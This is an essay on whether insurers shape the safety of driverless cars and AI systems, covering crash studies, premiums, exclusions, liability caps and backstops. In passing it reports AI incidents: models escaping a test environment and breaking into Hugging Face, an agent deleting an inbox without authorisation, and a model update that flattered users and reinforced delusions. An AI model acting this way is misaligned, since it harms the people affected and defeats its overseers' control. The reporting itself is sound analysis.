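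Waymo also stayed off freeways during the study period, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The study therefore can't show how safe Waymo's vehicles are at freeway speeds.

The same federal records can also make driverless cars look worse than they are. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators send a tow truck whenever a vehicle can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. If every tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, driverless vehicles seem to have about ten times the human share of reversing crashes, but the sample contains no reversing crashes if only the other vehicle's tow counts.

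Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the IIHS research independent and some of the strongest evidence yet. "Independent" is fair, since the insurers who fund IIHS have no obvious reason to favor Waymo and lose customers when people give up their cars for robotaxis. Jang reports that Kusano and colleagues had already compared Waymo with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and also found large reductions. That study came from Waymo itself, so insurers mainly added a second assessment from outside the company.

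That opinion covers one company. No other operator publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could count 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles but could not say whether that was many or few.

### From a third of crashes to two thirds

IIHS had been much less hopeful in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020). Its researchers examined more than 5,000 police-reported crashes and assumed that every vehicle drove itself, saw perfectly and never got drunk or fell asleep, but otherwise made the same choices as people. Under those assumptions, automation would prevent the 23% of crashes caused only by errors of perception and the 10% that involved an incapacitated driver. Preventing the rest would require designers to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Decisions such as speeding had contributed to about 40% of the crashes.

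Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies, replied that its members were already programming their vehicles to avoid many of those other errors. It put the preventable share at 72% but called such estimates "fundamentally speculative" (Bellon, *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention*).

Six years later, IIHS's figure of 68% is very close to the industry's and about twice its original estimate. The two IIHS figures measure slightly different things. The 2020 study considered crashes on all kinds of road that were serious enough for a tow truck and an ambulance, and assumed there were no human drivers. Waymo's cars share the road with human drivers, who sometimes hit them, so they would presumably do better without them.

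IIHS was also describing what would happen if driverless vehicles drove like people, and Waymo's evidently don't. IIHS may well have been right to warn that designers would have to choose caution over the passenger's convenience, but its implied pessimism about whether they would do so now looks mistaken, at least for Waymo in these cities.

### Half price for supervised miles

In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade began charging Tesla owners in Arizona about 50% less for each mile driven with Full Self-Driving switched on, although the system isn't driverless. Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) describes it as a driver-assistance system, and Tesla includes "Supervised" in its name. Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, said at the launch that "These things are not fully autonomous yet". He said the discount reflected how much safer a person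 was when using the system, not how well it drove alone.

The car needs recent Tesla hardware and software. With the owner's permission, Lemonade receives data directly from it and can tell which miles the system drove. If a customer pays 10 cents a mile and drives 1,000 miles in a month, 600 of them with the system on, the bill falls from $100 to $70.

A model's collision record usually changes a premium by 10% or less, but Lemonade's discount could be worth much more. Tesla owners pay an average of $4,149 a year for insurance, according to Recamara's *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*. If the whole premium depended on mileage, an owner who used FSD for half of all miles would save about $1,000, which a carmaker would be unlikely to ignore.

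The evidence for Lemonade's 50% discount is weak for a discount that large, because it comes from Tesla. Lemonade cites Tesla's report of 52% fewer crashes overall, with 63% fewer off the highway but only 14% fewer on it. Yet highway miles get the same discount. Drivers also decide when to use the system, and may switch it off in places or weather they find difficult. IIHS research on earlier partial automation found no convincing safety benefit once it looked for such differences.

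Lemonade's *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe* cites a newer Tesla claim of "7x fewer" collisions, which would be a reduction of about 86%. Lemonade's discount is still 50%, so the company apparently doesn't fully accept the new figure. Tesla's own insurance business has been even more cautious. Its discount for using the system was at most 10%, according to Electrek, although Tesla has more data on the system than anyone else.

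State insurance regulators have to approve the discount before Lemonade can offer it. Lemonade's *Insuring Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a presentation to state legislators, listed "Filing and approval of the discount" as the hurdle. By that summer the company was offering the discount in Arizona, Oregon, Indiana and Colorado, four of the ten states where it sold car insurance. Meanwhile, in March 2026, the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, upgraded an investigation of about 3.2 million Teslas after finding that the cars' driver-assistance system might not warn drivers about glare and other poor visibility until just before a crash. NHTSA has to upgrade an investigation in this way before it can seek a recall.

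Lemonade's discount also creates an unusual moral hazard. It rewards customers for using the system, but Lemonade can't reward the attention that makes the system safe unless it measures attention too. A driver who saves 5 cents a mile by switching the system on saves the same amount while reading messages. The driver may still be careful for other reasons, including the risk of being hurt in a crash.

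Lemonade says the discount should grow as Tesla's software improves, which would give Tesla a reason to improve it. But there is no known case so far of Tesla changing the system to satisfy Lemonade, and the discount mainly makes the existing product cheaper to use.

### Putting a price on a fleet

A vehicle with no supervising driver removes the problem of driver attention, but its insurance is still hard to price. Insurers normally set a premium from years of claims by similar drivers in similar places. A driverless fleet may have only a few years of experience, nearly all of it in a handful of cities, and a software update can change how it drives overnight.

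Actuaries have a standard way to deal with thin evidence, called credibility theory. They combine a group's own record with a broader average and give more weight to the record as it grows. In the simplest version, the weight is

own experience ÷ (own experience + K),

where K is larger when the record is noisy and smaller when groups really do differ from one another.

Jang applied a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles. The weights for the four cities ranged from 0.12 to 0.46. If Waymo usually had 4 crashes per million miles but only 2 in one city, the simple formula would estimate 3.76 for that city with a weight of 0.12, and 3.08 with a weight of 0.46. Halving the recorded crash rate would therefore lower the expected cost by only 6 to 23%. Even Waymo, which has by far the most driverless experience, would have to wait for an insurer to recognise a real improvement.

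An insurer can't safely rely on the average, because IIHS found such different results in Phoenix and San Francisco. Jang suggests relying more on data from cities with similar roads and traffic, but the advantage of that method would be detectable only with about twelve cities.

Software updates make the difficulty worse. An insurer that treated every release as a new product would have to restart the record each time, while one that treated no release as new would keep charging an operator for a dangerous fault it had already fixed. A sensible approach lies somewhere in between, but the insurer needs to know what changed in each release to find it. Axios' *Insurers weigh who to blame when a self-driving car crashes* reports that carmakers control the vehicle logs and system data, which makes it hard for insurers to set prices or investigate claims.

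### Fleets that insure themselves

A large operator may not need an outside insurer, because it can self-insure by setting money aside and paying claims itself. Insurers can't influence a self-insured robotaxi company's designs through premiums, because it pays none, or through ratings for car buyers, because its passengers buy rides rather than cars.

According to Smith's *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026), 38 states have rules on liability cover for automated vehicles, and many accept self-insurance, a deposit or a bond in place of a policy. The required amounts are small for a big technology company. California requires $5 million, no state requires more than $10 million, and 19 states require only as much as they do for ordinary cars. In Arizona, that is $25,000 for one injured person and $50,000 for everyone injured in a crash.

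It isn't clear how much risk Waymo now keeps. In 2018 it had outside policies for the 39 minivans it planned to test without drivers in California, but the state redacted the insurers' names and the amounts, according to *Waymo’s Driverless Application Is Scrubbed of Insurance Details* (Miller, 2018). Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that wanted the details released, said Waymo had called them trade secrets. A commentator in Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Robotaxis Mean for Auto Insurance* predicts that the companies that own large fleets will insure themselves.

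Self-insurance in one respect strengthens an operator's reason to be safe. The operator bears the whole cost of each claim, so there is no moral hazard and no delay while an insurer collects evidence. But no outside insurer checks the risk before agreeing to cover it, and HLDI would have no liability records from the fleet. A small operator also has less reason to be careful, because it may be unable to pay for a serious crash.

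Ordinary liability costs may be too low to matter much. At HLDI's average payments, the 75 property claims and 25 injury claims expected of human drivers in the Swiss Re study would cost about $1.06 million, while Waymo's eleven claims would cost about $103,000. The difference is just under 4 cents a mile. Claims against a rich company may well be larger than average, but it is hard to believe that this saving was anyone's reason for building a driverless car. A company could lose far more money if a single notorious crash ended its permission to operate.

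### Claiming from the developer

Other drivers still have insurers. If a robotaxi hits Ben's car, his insurer can bring a recovery action against the operator. In a simple case the operator may just pay. Some of the nine property damage claims in the Swiss Re study may have been recoveries of this kind.

If the operator disputes the claim, Ben's insurer may have to show that the software was faulty. The evidence is in the vehicle's logs, but NAMIC (2025), a trade association for mutual insurers, warns that no clear legal framework establishes who owns such data or who can see it. With $10,767 at stake, the insurer has even less reason to pursue a long dispute about software than one about brakes.

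A safe fleet produces few claims to pool, although pooling should in principle be easier when every vehicle may have the same fault. The joint suit in the earlier brake example needed at least 113 claims to be worthwhile. At the rate in the Swiss Re study, Waymo would have to drive almost 320 million miles to generate that many property damage claims. It passed 200 million miles in February 2026. All of the claims would also have to come from the same defect.

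Britain has tried to spare crash victims from having to prove that a self-driving vehicle was defective or that somebody was careless. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer has to pay the victim first. The victim only has to show that the vehicle caused the crash. The insurer may then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

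That gives the insurer a strong reason to find out what went wrong, but it does not make recovery easy. The insurer can recover only from someone who would have been liable to Ben anyway, so it may still have to prove a defect. The Act moves the cost and work of proving one from an injured person to a company with lawyers and engineers. It also lets an insurer limit what it pays a policyholder who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

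These insurance rules have been in force since 2021, but they apply only to vehicles the government has recognised as able to drive themselves, and by mid-2025 it had recognised none. A second law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, set up a fuller system for authorising them. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have that system fully in place in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026. So there has been little chance to see whether recoveries would influence design. It is unclear whether any insurer in Britain or the United States has won money from the developer of a driverless system over a defect.

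### What insurers asked of Congress

American insurers have put more visible effort into lobbying. In February 2026 NAMIC, whose members write 53% of the country's car insurance, sent the Senate commerce committee a statement on self-driving cars. NAMIC wanted federal regulators to judge how safely the vehicles perform, and states to keep control of insurance, liability, registration and licensing. It objected to a draft House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, because the bill's vague language might override state rules in these four areas once a manufacturer had prepared its own safety case.

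The *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026) also supported the AV Safety Data Act. That bill would require companies to report total mileage on public roads, collisions that injure other people, and incidents in which a vehicle stops unexpectedly or blocks emergency services. If Zoox and others had to report their miles, IIHS could calculate crash rates for them as it did for Waymo. This was the insurers' most useful request for safety, because the data would help regulators and the public as well as the companies setting premiums.

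A second trade association, APCIA, likewise asked Congress to leave insurance and liability to the states. It wanted vehicle owners to control the data their vehicles generate and be able to share it, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades* (2026). That would help Ana's insurer investigate a crash in a car she owned, but it would do little for Ben's insurer after a robotaxi crash, because the company the insurer wants to sue may own the robotaxi and therefore control its data. However, APCIA separately said that crash data should be available to determine what had happened.

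Keeping liability with the states protects a system that insurers already understand, so these requests were not only about safety. They were also far less specific than the old campaign for airbags, since neither association asked for particular equipment or a minimum standard of driving.

It is unclear how much of this Congress has since enacted. Companies still had no obligation to disclose their mileage in July, when IIHS complained about this. Its president, David Harkey, said the current system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues also called their own method of reading every crash description by hand unsustainable.

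### Looking for a decision that an insurer changed

No design or deployment decision by a driverless car company can clearly be traced to an insurer. In 2020 an executive at Mobileye, which develops driving systems, told Reuters that insurers were helping the industry list the road situations every driverless car should handle. Such a list could have shaped a company's software, but nobody has identified a resulting change. State insurance requirements could also stop a company from operating if no insurer would cover it, though a rich company can often post a bond instead.

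Insurers may have had more effect on public trust. Waymo publicised both Swiss Re studies, and favourable figures from an insurer and from IIHS presumably help when it wants to enter a new city. Insurers would then be helping to speed up deployment rather than making an unsafe product safer, though faster deployment could also prevent crashes if the vehicles remain as safe as they have been.

The order of events is evidence against insurers having played a larger role in making driverless vehicles safer. IIHS published poor ratings from its small overlap test, and carmakers then strengthened their cars. Waymo, by contrast, was already carrying passengers without a driver three years before the first Swiss Re study and six years before IIHS published its own results.

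## Pricing, exclusions and recovery in AI insurance

Business insurers often can't say whether they would have to pay for a loss caused by AI, because they wrote their policies without mentioning it, whereas car insurers know they will have to pay when a customer crashes. Insurers call this unstated coverage "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in March 2026 silent cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), led the report, and the co-authors include people from large insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

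### What the standard exclusions remove

Most American insurers build their general liability policies from forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. These policies cover a business for injuries, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation. ISO's new exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. The table follows Verisk's description of them, as reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

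| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Insurers can choose whether to use ISO's generative AI exclusions. ISO defines generative AI as a model trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The harm only has to "arise out of" such a system for an exclusion to apply. If a builder asks a chatbot to size one beam, does everything else by hand, and the beam later falls on somebody, the insurer could refuse the whole claim under the broadest ISO exclusion. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote an even broader exclusion, for "any actual or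 alleged use" of AI, so an accusation of AI use might be enough to remove cover.

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none a year earlier, and 2,369 were already in force, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that more than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions and that state commissioners approved over 80% of requests.

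It is much less clear how many businesses have lost cover. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on the same 2,369 records, but a record shows that an insurer is allowed to use an exclusion in one state, not how many policies contain it. AIG, for instance, obtained the option and said it had "no plans to implement" it. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

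A policy that doesn't mention AI isn't guaranteed to pay AI claims either. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing cover through revised definitions, which a customer could easily miss. The scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less worried. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies were already paying some AI claims and that a dedicated market would develop, as one did for hacking.

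Exclusions weaken the first premise of the argument from precedent, that insurers pay for losses that a product's design affects. An insurer that has excluded AI has little financial reason to make it safer. The business using the AI has more reason to be careful, because it must pay for any losses itself. But it probably can't test the model as well as an insurer with thousands of customers could, and it is unlikely to pay for research that would mostly help other companies.

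### Who sells AI cover

A small group of companies sells insurance that names AI explicitly. The table draws on CSIS and on *The coverage gap*.

| Seller | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AIUC | AI agents that pass its certification, up to $50 million per customer |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI |
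| Munich Re (aiSure) | Losses when a model performs worse than an agreed level |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Injuries, property damage and advertising claims involving AI at small businesses |
| CFC | AI losses under seven of its existing types of policy |

Munich Re has sold aiSure, which insures against AI errors, since 2018. For example, Munich Re and a lender might agree that a mortgage-screening model should make mistakes on no more than 2% of applications. If the rate reaches 5%, the policy pays for the resulting loss. This works best when both sides can measure mistakes, which is easier for mortgage screening than for an agent that negotiates contracts.

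Most of this insurance is for companies that deploy AI or build products on another company's model. Their insurers have no contract with the company that designed the model. An earlier AXA XL product, launched in October 2024, instead covered companies that developed or ran their own generative models, but not businesses that used a service such as ChatGPT.

The largest developers can buy much less cover than they might need. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover, arranged through the broker Aon. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said insurers didn't yet have enough capacity for the companies that provide the most advanced models.

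### What an underwriter can see

An underwriter can easily find out a company's revenue, number of employees and industry, but will find it harder to learn how the company uses AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that underwriters collected little data on customers' use of AI.

An underwriter can also ask for records of what an agent did, the number of tasks it runs, and the actions that need a person's approval. It can pay experts to attack the system and see whether it leaks data or breaks its rules. These tests can reveal differences between similarly capable models. Trout and colleagues cite research in which testers could extract far more copyrighted text from some such models than from others, apparently because the developers had used different safeguards.

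An insurer can't set a price from a test result alone. Suppose one agent makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000 test tasks and another makes one in 4 of every 1,000. Each runs 100,000 tasks a year, 1 error in 100 leads to a claim, and the average claim is $5,000. The first agent should cost its insurer $5,000 a year in claims and the second $20,000. The tests measure only the error rates, so the insurer has to guess how often errors lead to claims and how large those claims will be.

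The size of a loss is especially hard to predict, even when the error is of the same kind, such as AI stating something untrue. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, while a Minnesota solar company is seeking at least $110 million from Google over false statements in its AI search summaries.

The tests also go out of date. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate it would grow eightfold over a one-year policy, so an insurer that tested the agent only at the start could end up covering a very different product. Sometimes insurers can't test the product at all. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re complained in June 2026 that Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

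No insurer is known to publish a discount on AI cover for a particular safety measure. The closest equivalents are conditions of cover. AIUC requires certification, with quarterly tests, and QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act only if the customer can show that it follows the Act's governance rules. Like the cutoffs in IIHS's ratings, these conditions give companies a reason to meet the minimum but not to exceed it.

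Discounts have worked in some other fields. Malpractice insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted practices developed from pooled claims. AIUC's staff acknowledge in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers can't effectively reward good behaviour without good enough risk models, and that nobody yet has these for frontier AI, the most advanced systems.

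### The argument from cyber insurance

Insurers have faced similar problems with cyber insurance, which they began selling in the late 1990s, and many people in the industry expect AI cover to develop in the same way. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff think the comparison is a reason for pessimism. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they identify four obstacles that kept insurers from doing much to prevent cyberattacks, and expect most of them to be at least as serious for AI.

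Cyber insurers lacked data because companies generally had to report stolen personal data but not other attacks, and most kept those quiet to protect their reputations. Insurers built up their own claims records, but attackers changed their methods. Claims for ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. AI failures can also go unreported, and a victim may never learn that a hacker used AI.

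Insurers also couldn't judge how well a customer was protected. They sent long questionnaires, but might ask whether a company encrypted its data without asking whether it had set up the encryption properly. An insurer that asked for more risked losing the customer to a competitor. Insurers therefore based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing.

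Cyber insurers didn't know which protections worked best, even from their own claims. The lawyers they hired after an attack sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case the victim was sued. There is even less agreement about how to make AI safe. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells data to underwriters, says standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. She has a commercial interest in that figure, but it is plausible that a firewall can't stop a chatbot from inventing a discount.

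The last obstacle is that one attack could cause more damage than insurers could pay for, because many companies depend on the same few software and cloud providers. Insurers responded by limiting cover. A company with too little cover may then ignore the risk of disaster, because it couldn't pay for the damage anyway.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers in this position tend to reduce their customers' liability instead of the harm. Hiring a lawyer who keeps a damaging report out of court can be cheaper than preventing the next attack. They make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to produce good data. Swiss Re's and IIHS's studies of Waymo support that exception, though they show how much work it takes to make the data comparable.

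### Trout's reply

Trout, who works for AIUC, wrote a direct reply in January 2026. He accepts much of the history but thinks cyber insurers have recently begun to solve these problems.

He proposes continuous scanning as an answer to the questionnaires. Insurers now check customers' systems for weaknesses throughout the year, partly using information that cloud companies already hold. They could do something similar for AI by repeatedly attacking a customer's agent and watching how it responds. This would be much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear power plant and would catch some changes that an annual test misses.

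He also argues that lasting protections exist. Cyber insurers now widely require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and software that detects intruders on individual computers. An AI insurer could likewise refuse to cover a company that didn't meet a minimum standard. The insurer wouldn't need to price each safeguard exactly, but somebody would still have to know which safeguards belong in the standard.

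Finally, Trout argues that even crude premiums can help because they rise with activity. Suppose an insurer charges every company $20 per 1,000 agent tasks. A company that runs 10 million tasks pays $200,000, and would pay $400,000 if it doubled its use, so it has to count some of the possible harm as a cost of growing. But as Trout acknowledges, a company that halved its error rate would save nothing on its premium. And if another 10 million tasks would bring in $10 million, an extra $200,000 would do little to discourage a company from running them.

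Trout's best evidence for cyber insurers' recent success is that the business is profitable and that claims take a reasonable share of premiums. That shows insurers can set premiums high enough overall, but not that they prevented attacks, since an insurer can also restore its profits by doubling its prices. CSIS agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurance succeeded commercially without doing much to improve security. A nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, and so has a stake in the subject, sponsored the CSIS paper.

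Scanning and required controls make Schwarcz and Wolff's second and third obstacles look less permanent than they suggest, but it is unclear whether either practice has reduced harm. The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles imply. Both want the law to require companies to disclose more about AI risks and safeguards, and Trout accepts that insurers sometimes spend money on lawyers when spending it on safety would do more good.

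### When a deployer's insurer turns to the developer

Suppose Dana's freight company uses an AI agent to pay its hauliers. A fault in the underlying model leads the agent to accept forged invoices, and the company loses $2 million. Dana's policy covers the loss, so her insurer pays. The insurer can then seek to recover the money from the developer, but it takes over only the rights Dana had, subject to any limits she accepted in her contract.

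One of those limits is probably a cap on liability. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid it in the previous twelve months, and other large developers offer similar terms. If Dana paid $60,000, her insurer can recover at most 3% of the loss, which could easily be less than the cost of an expert and a lawyer.

Pooling claims can make a suit over faulty brakes worthwhile, but it doesn't remove the cap. If 1,000 companies like Dana's each lost $2 million, their insurers could split the cost of one investigation but would still recover at most $60 million of the $2 billion they had paid.

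Other clauses could block the claim sooner. A waiver of subrogation is a promise that the customer's insurer won't pursue the supplier at all. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers also often refuse to pay for consequential losses, such as business lost while a system is down. If Dana bought the agent from a software company that used the developer's model, she may have no contract with the developer. Her insurer could sue the developer for negligence, but many courts don't allow such claims for purely financial losses.

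An indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's loss, can help the insurer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against certain intellectual property claims. If Dana's agent had copied a photograph into an advertisement, the developer might have had to pay for the lawsuit. These promises don't cover injuries, discrimination, defamation or an agent's unauthorised actions. But if Dana had indemnified the developer against claims arising from her use of the model, her own liability insurer could end up paying for both companies.

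Even without these clauses, the insurer would have to prove what went wrong. The developer may reply that Dana gave the agent too much access, as Rosanes points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI lab. The reason was hard to reconstruct because the agent left few records and might not do the same thing twice.

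The contract's $60,000 cap doesn't bind outsiders. If the agent's mistake had injured Ben, who wasn't a party to the contract, neither he nor an insurer that paid him would be limited to that amount. They would still need a legal basis for the claim. In Britain they would usually have to prove negligence, because the law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software, but the earlier version of those rules produced few successful claims.

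A real case in July 2026 came close to this situation. OpenAI was testing models' hacking ability with safeguards switched off when the models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so no contractual cap applied. Hugging Face asked for a full record of what the models had done and $100 million of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when CSIS described the case. It is unclear whether any insurer has sued an AI developer to recover a claim, or recovered money from one without suing.

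These contracts let an AI developer leave most of a customer's loss with the customer's insurer. That insurer will want a safer model but has little power to make the developer pay for an unsafe one. Carmakers face a stronger threat from recovery actions than AI developers do, although those actions have rarely changed car designs.

### One fault, thousands of claims

Car crashes are mostly independent. A crash in Ohio doesn't make one in Oregon more likely. AI losses can be correlated, because thousands of businesses may depend on the same model. According to Trout and colleagues, three developers supply more than 80% of deployments.

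Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. The insurer should expect to pay $10 million a year on average in either case below.

| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | About 100 claims, costing $10 million | No claims |
| Bad year | About 130 claims, costing $13 million | 10,000 claims, costing $1 billion |

If losses were independent, the insurer would almost never see more than 130 claims, so charging a total of $13 million a year would be fairly safe. If the losses came from a shared fault, it would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owe $1 billion in the other, about 77 years of premiums.

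Dividing the customers among three developers helps somewhat. If each model has its own 1% chance of a serious fault, the insurer has about a 3% chance of losing at least $333 million in a year, which is still far more than it collects.

Car losses aren't completely independent either. Millions of Hyundais and Kias were easy to steal because they lacked immobilisers, but thieves still had to take them one at a time. A software fault can reach every user at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated a widely used model and withdrew the update a week later, after many people found the model too ready to flatter users and reinforce their delusions.

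Real AI losses should be less concentrated than those in the table. Many companies that build on these models keep a second developer's model as a backup, and developers can often fix a fault quickly. A backup helps most when the first model stops working, because the failure is obvious. If a model gives bad tax advice, the companies using it may not notice and switch until the claims arrive. No shared fault in an AI model has yet caused a major insured loss, according to Trout and colleagues.

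Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses caused by one developer's mistake. AI insurers have therefore kept their coverage limits low and often exclude large failures at the companies that supply the models.

Avraham and Porat expect insurers to work to prevent correlated losses like these. But refusing the risk also protects an insurer and is much easier than making someone else's model safer, and so far insurers have mostly refused it.

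### Why large developers may insure themselves

A developer that can't buy enough cover can set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. The parent pays premiums to the captive, which may pass part of the risk on to outside insurers. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this, and Google, Microsoft and Meta have used captives for other risks.

A captive can make sense for a company with plenty of money and better information about its own models than any insurer has. Moral hazard is low as long as the parent can pay, as with a self-insured robotaxi fleet. But Trout wants to bar pure captives from meeting any legal requirement to insure against catastrophe. They aren't independent enough to restrain the parent, and they don't help developers solve shared problems. A smaller developer may also be unable to fund one.

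Self-insurance also works least well for the largest harms. If a developer has $20 billion and could cause $100 billion of damage, it can't lose more than $20 billion, whatever its captive insurer has promised, so it has too little reason to spend money preventing the largest disasters. Proposals for a mutual insurer, a legal mandate or government support all try to address this problem.

### A mutual insurer and the nuclear record

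Trout would prefer developers to form their own nonprofit mutual insurer. Each would pay according to its risk and how much AI it deployed. Because members would share one another's losses, OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, would each have a financial reason to care about the other's safety practices. Afroze proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents, based on the mutual clubs that shipowners began forming in 1855.

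Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an organisation to inspect plants, accredit training and share reports of problems. Their mutual insurer lowered premiums for good results. Serious incidents have since fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers a good deal of the credit. Government inspectors and the operators' fear of another accident presumably deserve much of it too.

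Nuclear insurers were also surprisingly good at judging a risk with little history. By the 1970s they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate means one incident every four years, and the government's means one every 200 years.

Nuclear insurance shows that insurers can price a catastrophe without a long record of claims, but it doesn't show that they could do the same for AI. There were only about 100 reactors, they stayed in one place, and their designs changed slowly. The companies running them mostly served different regions, so they lost little by sharing safety information. AI developers compete for the same customers and might not want a rival's experts inspecting an unreleased model.

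A voluntary scheme might also be small. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. It estimates that five large developers might each pay about $10 million a year. Their combined $50 million would buy $350 million to $500 million of protection, at an annual cost of 10 to 14% of the amount covered. That is at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

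Each developer's payment would depend partly on an independent safety score. If a better score cut a developer's rate from 14% to 10% on $100 million of cover, the developer would save $4 million a year. According to the article, frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance, so the saving alone probably wouldn't change much.

### A mandate or a federal backstop

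A government could require AI developers to buy insurance, as states do with drivers. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for this, citing nuclear power as a model, and Weil also wants developers to carry liability cover. Trout favours requiring cover only for catastrophes, because markets and lawsuits already discourage some smaller harms and a broader requirement would give insurers less reason to focus on catastrophes.

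Insurers don't sell enough of this cover. A law that required $10 billion of insurance in a market that offers a few hundred million would amount to a ban, unless it let developers use captives, which Trout wants to prevent. He suggests that if developers didn't form a mutual, the government could more or less force insurers to create a joint company to cover them. That could work, but insurers would probably charge a lot to take a risk they don't want.

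A backstop is a government promise to pay for losses above a certain size. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurance pays first for nuclear accidents, then all the operators contribute, and the government provides a backstop. CSIS describes a possible AI version from the AIUC-led report, with roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

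Suppose five developers contribute equally to a $20 billion fund, and one of them causes a $50 billion disaster. Private insurance pays the first $500 million, each developer pays $4 billion, and the government pays the remaining $29.5 billion. The developer at fault pays 8% of the total from its own money. Whether that makes it less careful depends on how much it could have paid without the backstop. If it had only $4 billion, the backstop mainly helps the victims. If it had $50 billion, the backstop saves it $46 billion, and the moral hazard could be severe.

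The fund could also run short after a disaster. If developers contributed only then, they might have to find $4 billion each just as investors were abandoning AI companies. Collecting the money in advance would avoid this, but would cost developers more in years without a disaster.

There would also be disputes about which losses counted. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, Merck and its insurers fought over roughly $1.4 billion until 2024, largely about whether an exclusion for acts of war applied. Unlike a nuclear accident, which happens at a known plant, a faulty AI model could cause small losses at thousands of businesses that don't at first realise they share a problem. CSIS therefore recommends preparing a backstop now but setting its size only once there is better data on losses.

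A backstop may still be worth having because it could keep ordinary insurance available. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, and construction projects stalled until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI disaster causes about $100 billion of direct damage but costs the American economy several trillion, partly because insurers suddenly stop covering AI. Government support could limit the wider economic loss. It would do much less to prevent the disaster, unless developers had to meet a safety standard to qualify for the support.

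## What shared testing of AI would require

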